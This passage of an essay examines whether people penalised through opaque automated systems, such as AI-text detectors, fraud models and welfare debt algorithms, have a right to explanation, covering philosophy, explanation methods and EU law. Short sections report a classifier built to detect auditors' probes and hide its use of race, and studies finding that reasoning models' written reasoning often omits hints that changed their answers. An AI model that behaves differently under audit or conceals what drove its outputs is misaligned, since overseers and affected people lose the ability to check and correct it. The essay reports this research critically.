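She concludes that people have a right to explanation in such institutions. That right would apply to an office that uses paper files as much as to one that uses a learned model.

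The third premise may seem too strong, since evidence of unfairness might be enough. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get a series of low-skill jobs that all required personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the American regulator. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. Vredenburgh thinks they need a normative explanation, which gives the rule and why the institution considers it appropriate. To plan ahead, they also need a causal explanation of what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule.

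Critics object mainly to the cost of giving explanations. An explanation simple enough for anyone to follow may leave out what mattered, while an accurate one may be useless to a person who cannot afford an expert. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would solve this but would cost the institution too much. Vredenburgh replies that institutions need only describe their rules at a high level, provided that they also give people free access to experts and advocates. Welfare caseworkers used to provide this help. A state senator she quotes said that when Indiana tried automating its welfare system, claimants received denials for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to tell them which document or signature was missing.

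She uses Robodebt to show that a general description can be enough. Once campaigners publicised the averaging method, people could see what was wrong with their debts without learning how officials had handled their own files. But Robodebt's fault was in a rule that affected everyone, so publishing the rule exposed the fault. A general description of Beth's detector, such as "it compares essays with AI writing", would not explain why it went wrong in her case. A student adviser who saw many flagged students might notice a pattern in the errors, but with one error in 1,000 flags there may be no pattern.

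Both students knew that they should not use a chatbot, so the university has arguably respected their ability to plan. Beth followed the rule and failed anyway. She cannot hold anyone to account for the mistake, so Vredenburgh's argument supports her complaint.

### Authority over other people

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that reasons also matter to people who have not lost anything. According to the summary of his later work in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), anyone who uses software to settle and enforce an institution's norms is governing people, including a private company that polices online behaviour. Governing power is legitimate only if the community can hold those who use it to account. The community cannot do that without knowing how they use it, so they owe the public an explanation.

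A university may still owe an explanation of how it chooses whom to penalise, even if 999 of every 1,000 penalties fall on cheats. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) sets out Lazar's distinction between three questions: whether the right person holds a power, whether she uses it in the right way, and whether she uses it for the right ends. Lazar argues that justifying the outcome addresses only the last of these. A mayor who made himself a judge and happened to convict only guilty people would still have had no authority to convict them.

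People also disagree, often reasonably, about what counts as a good enough justification. One student may accept one false accusation in 1,000 flags for the sake of honest grades, while another may find any avoidable false accusation intolerable. In a 2018 article on algorithmic accountability, Binns proposes settling such disputes by public reason, which means justifying a system by principles that everyone subject to it could accept despite their other differences. Honest students might well accept the detector on these terms, because it protects the value of their grades and each of them runs only a tiny risk. It is much harder to see why they would accept a rule that gives a wrongly accused student no way to show that the accusation is false.

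Lazar's argument supports informing the public more than it supports giving Beth reasons. On his view, the community should learn whether the training data are suitable evidence, whether the process is robust, and whether the system reaches the right decisions for the right reasons. The university could publish all its tests and its threshold and still tell Beth nothing about her essay. A public body has less freedom to disclose only that much. In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone discusses the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. He argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, although AI can make this harder.

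### Due consideration

Anna may also have a complaint if, as David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue, decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Someone who makes a serious decision about another person should base it on relevant considerations, and should have good grounds for thinking they are relevant. A decision-maker who relies on an opaque system may not know what the result depends on, and so may fail in this duty even when the result is correct. A judge who convicted a guilty defendant by tossing a coin would wrong the defendant in much the same way.

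The detector's record is a good reason to trust it, since it is far more accurate than a coin toss and the features it uses must have something to do with cheating. But a good record does not show that the detector responded to what the student did, so it does not settle the matter.

A cheating detector can be accurate without using anything a student wrote. If 999 of the 1,000 students on a module cheated, a detector that had simply learned to flag everyone enrolled would be right 999 times in 1,000.

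### Punishing on statistics alone

Philosophers of law have long argued about why some evidence can justify a penalty when more reliable evidence cannot. If a university knew only that 999 of the 1,000 students in a module had cheated, most people would think it wrong to fail one of them on that basis. Yet they would accept the word of an invigilator who reported seeing that student copy, although invigilators surely make more than one mistake in 1,000 reports.

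Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in a 1986 article on individualised evidence that evidence against a person should have the right causal connection with what that person did. The invigilator's report of copying has this connection because he saw it happen, but the enrolment list does not, because it would include the student whatever she had done.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explain the difference in terms of sensitivity, meaning that the evidence would not have pointed to the student if she had been innocent. The invigilator would probably not have reported a student who was only writing, but the enrolment list would have been the same. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of its connection to incentives, not for its own sake. If a student knows that the university will fail everyone in the module, the penalty gives her no incentive to be honest.

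A score from a real AI-text detector is more like the invigilator's report than the enrolment list, because using a chatbot changes the words of the essay, and the words determine the score. A student who writes her own essay will usually get a different result from the one she would have got by using a chatbot. So although the detector relies on statistics, its score can give the university more than merely statistical evidence about her. Robodebt did worse on this test, because its averaging rule produced an apparent overpayment for people with uneven earnings whether or not they had reported those earnings honestly.

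A detector that analyses essays and one that uses enrolment lists could both be right 999 times in 1,000, so the university cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone which kind of evidence it has. It needs to know at least what information goes into the score and whether the score changes when a student does her own work. It could learn much of this by testing, even if nobody could explain any individual flag.

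The university could also test Beth by asking her to write a similar piece under supervision and running the detector on it. If her natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector will flag her whether or not she uses one, so its general record is a poor guide to her case. A second flag would be strong evidence that the first was a mistake. If the detector didn't flag the supervised piece, that would count against her only a little, because people write differently under supervision.

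In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the decision to fail her may be epistemically correct, because the features of her essay make cheating very likely and the university has accepted that level of risk. It is still normatively incorrect, because the university's principle is to fail students who cheated and she did not. They argue that she should be able to overturn the decision with evidence about herself that the model did not take into account. The supervised piece would be such evidence, and she could use it without knowing why the detector flagged her essay.

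### Human decision-makers are opaque too

John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from software often hold it to a double standard. People's judgements depend on biases and habits they may not notice, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that moved them. The admissions officers described earlier, who marked down essays on a hunch, are an example.

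This is a good objection to anyone who wants to know everything that happened inside the model, since nobody can give a complete account of a lecturer's thinking either. But the explanations that matter for legitimacy, as Lazar points out, concern the procedure the institution followed and the evidence it used, and these do not depend on how well people know their own minds. If a lecturer fails a student because two paragraphs match a published article, a panel can compare the texts. It makes little difference whether he first became suspicious because he disliked the student, as long as the match is real and he treats other students the same way.

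A detector that gives no explanation is comparable to a lecturer who says only that he can always tell. Even if he had been right 999 times in 1,000, a university that took fairness seriously would ask him to point to something in the essay. It should require the same when it relies on software. Where human decision-makers are allowed to explain less, as the admissions officers were, the double standard is a reason to ask more of them.

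One reason to hold software to a higher standard than a single lecturer is that a popular detector can repeat the same mistake at every university that uses it, while a lecturer's mistakes affect only their own students.

### Accuracy and gaming

The best-known case for putting accuracy ahead of explanation is Alex John London's 2019 article on black-box medical decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it did. If an opaque system diagnoses a disease more accurately than one that doctors can interpret, insisting on the interpretable system may lead to avoidable deaths.

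The same could be true of accusations. Suppose the university replaced its detector with one that gives clear reasons but is right in only 980 of 1,000 flags. The new detector would flag 20 innocent students instead of one. Even if Beth had no chance of clearing herself under the old detector, the new one would produce fewer wrongful penalties only if appeals cleared more than 95% of the innocent students it flagged. If the new detector were right 995 times in 1,000, appeals would still have to clear more than 80% of them.

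Still, punishment differs from medicine in ways that weaken the comparison. A patient normally wants what the doctor wants and can refuse the treatment. If a drug does not work, a trial can show it, because researchers can see who recovers. When a university wrongly fails a student, the result looks the same as a deserved fail, so the university may never discover the mistake. Citron similarly argues that officials might study and fix the matching software for the American "No Fly" list if a terrorist got onto a plane, but would probably not investigate why it flagged a four-year-old. An institution that corrects only the mistakes it notices can come to overestimate its system's accuracy.

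So the university would have to explain how it knows that the detector is right 999 times in 1,000. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a division of labour in which experts establish a model's reliability from its track record, and the public is entitled to know that they have done so to a proper standard. The institution and its developers bear the burden of showing this. A person who contests a decision about herself, however, has to find an error in one case, and the model's high average accuracy does not help her find it. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue both that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores.

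Disclosure can also help cheats, as in the earlier example of a student who edited out suspicious phrases. Vredenburgh replies that an institution can explain what leads to the result it wants rather than the signals it uses to detect that result. A university can tell everyone that they satisfy the rule by writing their own essays, and cheats will learn nothing from that. This is sound advice for the future, but it does not help Beth, who needs to know what already went wrong. The university could explain that by showing her adviser the relevant signals in confidence.

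### The argument that there is no such right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the most popular versions of the right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, unobtainable, or a worse way to get what people want from it than some alternative. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable uses of science in public policy.

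In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor doubts that anyone can extract the kind of reasons people want from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their results instead. An audit that compared error rates between groups of students might protect them better than thousands of explanatory letters that nobody understood.

Beth's case partly supports this view. The supervised test might clear her even if nobody explains why the detector flagged her. She most needs a chance to present such evidence to someone who is willing to overrule the detector. Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation is useless without an appeals process, but adds that a person without an explanation may not know whether to appeal.

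Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. That may well be true of automated decisions in general, such as those on loans and job applications. It is less convincing for penalties, because a penalty depends on a claim that a particular person did a particular thing. The shopper whom staff accused of stealing meat could not look for a receipt or an alibi without knowing the date of the alleged theft. She had a claim to know the charge and the evidence for it, whether or not anyone could explain how the software compares faces.

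This suggests a narrower right than the one Karlan and Kugelberg attack. A person facing a serious penalty should be told what she is supposed to have done, which rule it broke and what evidence the institution has, and then have a real chance to answer. If the only evidence is a model's score, and nobody can tell her anything about it that she could test, she cannot answer the case against her, and the institution should look for other evidence before it imposes the penalty. Whether technical methods can turn a score into something she could test is a separate question, as is how far the law already requires institutions to disclose their grounds.

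### When the claim is strongest

Giving reasons takes time and money, so a video platform that delays a comment should not have to explain as much as an agency that stops someone's food money. Vredenburgh says the right to an explanation does not apply where the stakes are low. Where they are high, she asks more of an institution that imposes harms or withholds entitlements than of one that distributes benefits. A rejected job applicant can usually apply elsewhere, and a brief general explanation may be enough as long as every applicant gets one, but a person accused of fraud may need a human expert on her side.

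The institution's power matters because it affects who can find out the truth. When an institution controls both the penalty and most of the evidence, as the Australian government did under Robodebt, it is unreasonable to expect the penalised person to guess what they are accused of. A small shop that asks someone to leave has much less power, unless it shares its watchlist with hundreds of other shops.

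Vredenburgh treats an institution as non-voluntary if it distributes goods so important that people cannot reasonably do without them. A student can in theory change university in her final year, and a driver can close his Uber account, but both may lose too much for this to be a real choice. Leaving also helps less when every institution uses the same software, since Beth's style could get her flagged wherever she went. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about credit, arguing that a detailed explanation of any one scoring model would matter less if banks had to use several different ones.

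| Penalty | What the person loses | Can she leave? | What she can reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delayed comment | A little time | Easily | A general rule |
| A ban from one shop | Convenience and perhaps reputation | Usually, unless shops share the watchlist | The alleged incident and the image used |
| A failed essay | A grade, perhaps a degree | Only at great cost | The evidence, and a hearing before the mark is final |
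| A terminated channel | An audience and perhaps a living | Rarely to anything comparable | The videos or account links at issue, and a reply from someone who has examined them |
| A benefit debt | Money for food and rent | No | The full calculation, and proof from the agency |

The last column is a judgement about fairness, and a person who gives more weight to cost or to catching offenders might ask for less in the middle rows. The unexplained detector would be acceptable for the first row, where a mistake does almost no harm. In the third row, the university could use it to decide which students to interview. If the university failed Beth on the flag alone, she would suffer for the detector's one mistake in 1,000 and have no way to show that she had been wrongly flagged.

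## What an explanation of an opaque system can show

Researchers have developed several ways to explain a single result from a model that nobody can read directly. Some help a person avoid being flagged again but do little to show that the original flag was a mistake.

Take an invented case. A ride-hailing platform suspends Samir, a driver, for suspected fraud. In one week he made six long detours and abandoned four trips he had accepted. The platform's model gives him a score of 0.80, and the threshold for suspension is 0.70. The platform does not know that the city had closed the bridge on his usual route that week. It could explain the suspension in any of these ways:

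| Form | What the platform sends Samir |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Detours added 0.40 to your score and abandoned trips added 0.30." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With three detours instead of six, you would have kept your account." |
| Matching evidence | The map and dashcam clip of a detour at 14:05 on Tuesday |
| Written rationale | "Your routes suggest that you lengthened trips to raise fares." |

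### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a result among the inputs that produced it. One widely used method is LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of Samir's record and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the original:

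g = w₀ + w₁ × detours + w₂ × abandoned trips

If w₁ is large and positive, more detours go with a higher score among records like Samir's.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory, a player's fair share of a payout that the players earned together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and an input's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every order in which the inputs could be added.

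Suppose a typical driver scores 0.10. With Samir's detours alone the score would be 0.30, with his abandoned trips alone 0.20, and with both 0.80. The detours add 0.20 if they are counted first and 0.60 if they are counted second, so their share is the average, 0.40. The abandoned trips add 0.10 or 0.50, so their share is 0.30. The two shares add up to 0.70, the whole difference between Samir's score and a typical driver's. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that LIME does not guarantee this.

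A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion combinations to check, so SHAP usually approximates. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), SHAP's general-purpose approximation assumes that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Driving records violate the independence assumption because drivers who take long detours have time for fewer trips. Part of Samir's attribution may therefore rest on scores for weeks that no driver could have had.

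Samir learns from the attribution which parts of his record to check, but not which six trips count as detours. The figure of 0.40 does not show whether he had a good reason for those detours.

Attribution is probably more useful to the engineers who maintain the model. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 92.4% accuracy. LIME removed words one at a time and showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset, so it would have failed on ordinary documents. An engineer who found a similar fault in the fraud model could correct it for every driver.

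### Conflicting and manipulated attributions

LIME and SHAP can give different answers about the same driver without either having a bug. Suppose Samir's score depends only on whether he has more than three detours and more than two abandoned trips. If LIME's copies all have between four and eight detours and between three and five abandoned trips, they all score 0.80, and LIME gives both inputs a weight of zero. SHAP gives detours 0.40 and abandoned trips 0.30, because it compares Samir with a typical driver rather than with drivers much like him.

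In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they surveyed tended to settle these conflicts by rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's sampling of altered copies as a source of uncertainty, so even two runs of LIME on Samir's record could produce different weights.

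A platform could also deceive Samir deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that based its predictions about real defendants on race. When it detected the artificial records that explanation methods create, it used an irrelevant input instead. LIME then ranked that input as the most important one. The trick worked less well on SHAP but still often succeeded, so an auditor who relied on either method could have cleared a racist classifier.

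### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions. They write the search for the nearest alternative record x′ as

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Samir's record, f is the model, y′ is the score he would have needed, and d is the distance between the two records. The search raises λ until the new score is close enough to the target, while keeping d as small as possible. It calculates d by dividing each change by how much that input typically varies among people, then adding up the results.

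Which explanation Samir gets depends on a choice of scale that he never sees. Cutting his detours from six to three would have lowered his score to 0.20, and cutting his abandoned trips from four to two would have lowered it to 0.30. Either change would have saved his account. If every event counts equally, the change in abandoned trips is smaller, two events rather than three, so he hears about those. But if detours typically vary by two a week and abandoned trips by one, dividing each change by that variation gives 1.5 for detours and 2 for abandoned trips, so he hears about his detours instead.

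Either message is mainly advice for next time, and not very good advice for an honest driver. While the bridge is closed, Samir can reduce his detours only by refusing or abandoning trips across the river, and the model also counts abandoned trips against him. A cheating driver would learn that he can safely make three fraudulent detours a week.

### Clips and written reasons

The map and the clip, like a proctoring video, show an event that the accused person can explain, so they are more useful for contesting the suspension. Samir can point to the barrier across the road and find the city's closure notice. But the platform may have picked the trip that looks worst. He needs the records of all six detours and the part of each recording before the turn.

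A written rationale from a language model is the easiest form of explanation to read, and perhaps also to trust too much. If a separate fraud model produced the score, the language model has only the information about the case that the platform gives it, and it may add a motive that isn't in the data. If the language model made the decision itself, its stated reasoning may leave out what influenced it.

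Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint such as a professor's supposed answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Similarly, a support agent's note calling Samir dishonest could affect the decision even if the rationale mentioned only his routes.

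The problem varies a lot between models and tasks. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing was larger than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly for it each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in 0.04%. Later that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models almost always revealed a hint if they had to work through it in writing to use it. That is less reassuring in Samir's case, because a model needs little written reasoning to find six detours suspicious. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

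Samir can still use the rationale if he treats it as a list of claims to check. He can check a claim that he circled the airport twice against the GPS record, but he cannot check a statement about what his routes "suggest" in the same way.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that institutions should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use interpretable ones for serious decisions. She pointed out that an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of drivers, it is wrong for the other 10%, and an individual driver cannot tell which group they are in.

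She also argued that simple models are not usually less accurate when the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or number of trips. One of her examples is a model that uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

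The invented fraud model could be just as simple. If the platform suspended every driver with more than three detours and more than two abandoned trips in a week, Samir could see at once why it suspended him. But the rule would not account for the bridge closure, and cheats could stay just below its limits. Robodebt's averaging rule was also simple, and it still produced false debts.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to text and video, because a single word or pixel means little on its own. For images, she recommends models that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples. A video platform could show a creator which earlier clip hers resembled, and she could argue that the resemblance was innocent. An AI-text detector could show that a student's sentence resembles one from a chatbot, but this would be less useful because people write such sentences too.

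### Recourse and contestation

An explanation gives recourse if it shows a person how to get a better result next time, and it supports contestation if it gives her grounds to challenge the result she already has. Huang and Grote point out that advice for next time assumes the decision was sound, while a person who contests the decision thinks it was not. The institution may also prefer that she never finds the error. Huang and Grote set a fairly low bar for supporting contestation. The explanation must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to reverse the decision.

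They then test counterfactuals against three kinds of mistake, of which discrimination is the most promising case. If Samir learned that he would have kept his account if he had lived in another district, he would have a strong reason to demand a review. But the model might clear him only if both his district and his language were different. With ten inputs that the platform should not use, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

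The platform could also choose which true counterfactual to send. Huang and Grote call it "explanation hacking" when an institution chooses explanations that suit it. They argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper input, even if a smaller change would also have altered the result.

In their second case, the model's general pattern does not fit the individual. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. However, he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why it was wrong in his case, whereas Samir needs no such expertise to explain a closed bridge.

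The third kind of mistake is an error in the data. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but the bank might send her one about something else. Sending her the record and asking her to check it would be simpler and more reliable. The same goes for Samir if a GPS fault created three of his recorded detours.

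Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several "what if" questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the system. This would make it harder for the institution to choose a convenient explanation. It would also cost more, and it could expose trade secrets, private data or ways to cheat, so Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions. They leave open how much of this cost a society should accept.

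Freiesleben and colleagues set a higher standard by asking what should make the institution reverse its decision. Suppose Samir made four detours and was suspended, while an almost identical driver who made three was not. If similar people should get similar treatment, the model made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be that the other driver wasn't suspended.

They prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's result rarely changes. Even if people's intuitions about a case are right, a conflict between those intuitions and these explanations shows only that the model is wrong about some case similar to the person's. Nearly every model is, so the conflict is a weak reason to restore an account. It might still be enough, under Huang and Grote's lower standard, to make someone look at the trips.

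Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the platform trains ten models on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and six suspend Samir while four do not. Whichever answer his record supports, at least four of the ten models are wrong. If the platform picked one at random, it would therefore have at least a 40% chance of picking a model that gives the wrong answer. This reasoning holds only if the record is accurate and the platform has no reason to prefer the model it chose. The disagreement shows that Samir's suspension may have depended on an arbitrary choice, but not that he is innocent.

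The second is a wrong input whose correction changes the result. This would apply to Samir if he really made three detours. The platform could reject this argument only by doubting its own model. The third is evidence that the model never considered, as in Beth's case. For Samir, that would be the closure notice. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence does not increase the average number of mistakes an ideal decision-maker makes. A real reviewer is not ideal and may believe a forged notice, so the notice should be checked, but this risk does not justify refusing to read it.

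They accept that testing several models, answering "what if" questions and reading new evidence would all cost money. They suggest that an institution that cannot support a challenge in these ways should perhaps not automate the decision. They also assume that the institution wants to follow its own rules and stop punishing innocent people, and they leave open who should provide the evidence if it doesn't want to.

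Samir may also object to the rule itself, such as one that defines every long detour as fraud, even a detour around a closed bridge. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that a justification of the system would help people choose where to complain. Samir might use the ordinary appeal to correct a wrong fact, but go to a union or regulator about an unfair rule.

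### A right to test the system

Stewart argues that people need a legal right to evidence they can use to test a decision. Another comparison from the court cases described earlier weakly supports this. Challengers with access to evidence succeeded 94% of the time, whether or not they had received a detailed explanation. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. The selection problem already mentioned applies here too, the groups without evidence are tiny, and Stewart's tables give conflicting figures for their combined total (11 and 13 finished cases).

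He calls his main proposal counterfactual interrogation. The person changes the inputs herself and sees how the result changes, without seeing the inside of the model. A platform that had to follow the proposal would provide the following:

| What the platform hands over | How it could help Samir | Limits and costs |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded inputs and the result | He can check whether the detours happened | Staff must find and correct errors |
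| Comparable cases or overall figures | He can see whether other drivers near the bridge lost their accounts | The platform must protect other drivers' data |
| A test version of the model that judged him | He can change an input and see the new score, its margin of error and his new percentile rank | He must ask within 30 days and gets 50 tests |
| Logs, kept for three years | He can show what the system did | If the original model is gone, the presumption favours him |
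| A report in plain language | He can attach it to an appeal | Public services would help with difficult cases |

In Stewart's main example, a hiring system gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. She can appeal on that basis, and the employer must then explain why the year matters. Other grounds for appeal include a change that moves an applicant by more than 15 percentile points. A large difference in score does not prove discrimination, because someone still has to judge whether the two versions of the application should have received the same score.

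Stewart estimates that the testing infrastructure would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. He bases this on the cost of handling credit disputes in the United States ($5 to $10 each) and requests for personal data in Europe (€15 to €50 each). He expects few people to use the right, because 200 million American consumers file about 8 million credit disputes a year, a rate of 4%.

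That is probably too optimistic for penalties. The 200 million includes everyone with an active credit record, not just people a lender has refused, and drivers who have lost their income would surely complain more often. Investigating six trips properly would also cost more than $10. If a platform suspended 100,000 drivers a year and 30% asked for a review that cost $50, it would spend $1.5 million on reviews. A large company could afford that, but a small one might struggle.

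Samir would not get to run the tests himself either. Stewart thinks direct access is too risky in fraud detection, where cheats would use it to learn how to avoid a flag. He suggests a licensed representative, who could examine the system in confidence and report what matters for the appeal. A platform might still build a model that behaves better during tests than in real use, like the classifier in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Stewart compares this to cheating on car emissions tests, and proposes surprise audits and penalties to deter it.

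The tests suit Maria's case better than Samir's. They can expose a model that reacts to an irrelevant detail, but no number of them will show that the city closed a bridge. Samir needs the trip records more than the 50 tests, and Stewart's proposal at least includes those records.

### Trust and fewer appeals

An explanation may also affect whether people appeal. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a 2026 study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

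| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers see this as a gain in legitimacy. A court that explains its decisions shows respect for the people it judges, who may accept a loss more readily if they think the process was fair. Fewer pointless appeals would also save everyone time and money. People who received explanations were still inclined to appeal, with an average intention above the middle of the scale.

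The same figures could also mean explanations pacify people who should appeal. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. A polite but misleading letter might also make people feel respected, and the reported results do not separate correct rulings from mistaken ones. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 100 drivers, and 60 would appeal if they received no explanation. If a reassuring letter reduces that number to 45, 15 more drivers stay suspended without appealing, while the platform's appeal figures look better.

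To tell the two readings apart, researchers would have to give explanations for both correct and mistaken decisions. A useful explanation should discourage appeals mainly among people who have no grounds for one. An explanation that discouraged innocent people just as much would be pacifying them.

Responses to an imagined ruling cannot show how people behave after a real one. The participants lost nothing, and they might not do what they said they would if they faced a deadline, a fee or unpaid rent. Samir also knows why he took the detours, so an explanation that convinces a stranger may make him angrier. There is little better evidence so far. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted case handling in a UK justice setting had affected the person concerned.

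## What the law requires institutions to disclose

A penalised person has a legal right to some records and explanations. Which ones she can demand depends on where she lives, whether a public body or a company penalised her, and how much of the decision was made by software. The table applies the main rules to a student whose university failed her for using AI, a creator whose channel a platform closed, and a benefit claimant facing an agency's demand for money.

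| What the law offers | Student | Creator | Claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: her data, and the logic of an automated decision | Data, but perhaps logic only if the detector in effect decided | Data, and logic if software closed the channel | Data, and logic if software raised the debt, unless national law restricts it |
| EU: a statement of reasons from a platform | No | Yes, except for some spam | No |
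| EU: an account of a high-risk AI system's role | For exam monitoring, but doubtful for AI-text detection | No | If the software counts as AI |
| US: constitutional notice and a hearing | At public universities | No | Yes |
| Australia: a general notice in a privacy policy | At universities under the federal privacy act | Yes | Yes |

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers universities, platforms and benefit agencies. Under Article 15, people can ask an institution for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If software made a decision about them, they can also ask under Article 15(1)(h) for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences they can expect.

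Legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. In the 2017 article *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A lender can tell every applicant in advance which kinds of data its credit score uses, but it can tell an applicant how it weighted her own data only after scoring her. They argued that the GDPR guarantees the general description but not an explanation of an individual result. The clearest promise of such an explanation is in recital 71, which is part of the law's non-binding preamble. An earlier draft included the right, and lawmakers seem to have deliberately left it out of the final text.

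In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that the information must at least allow a person to use her other rights under the GDPR.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, took a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment firm, scored her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, which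 contradicted the score.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough. The firm added nothing to its answer, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the answer sufficient. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what she was entitled to know.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Even if the system is complicated, the institution must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Without this explanation, they could hardly exercise their right under Article 22 to contest the decision.

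An explanation must be concise and intelligible, so it is not enough for a firm to hand over a formula or describe every step in the calculation. For a credit score, the CJEU suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the firm could choose one that is true but hides its own mistake.

CK has some protection against that. The general right of access lets her obtain the data and check them, and the firm must explain any difference between the real result and the one it reported to her. But she may still be unable to verify the explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the firm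 had applied the rule it described. The CJEU did not make such a list a minimum requirement. According to *Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026), the ruling leaves open what information counts as meaningful.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance for all cases. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much of it the person may see. Protecting the company's secrets should not leave the person with no information at all.

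This procedure could work well for a cheating detector, because an authority could check whether the university's explanation was true without publishing anything that would help cheats.

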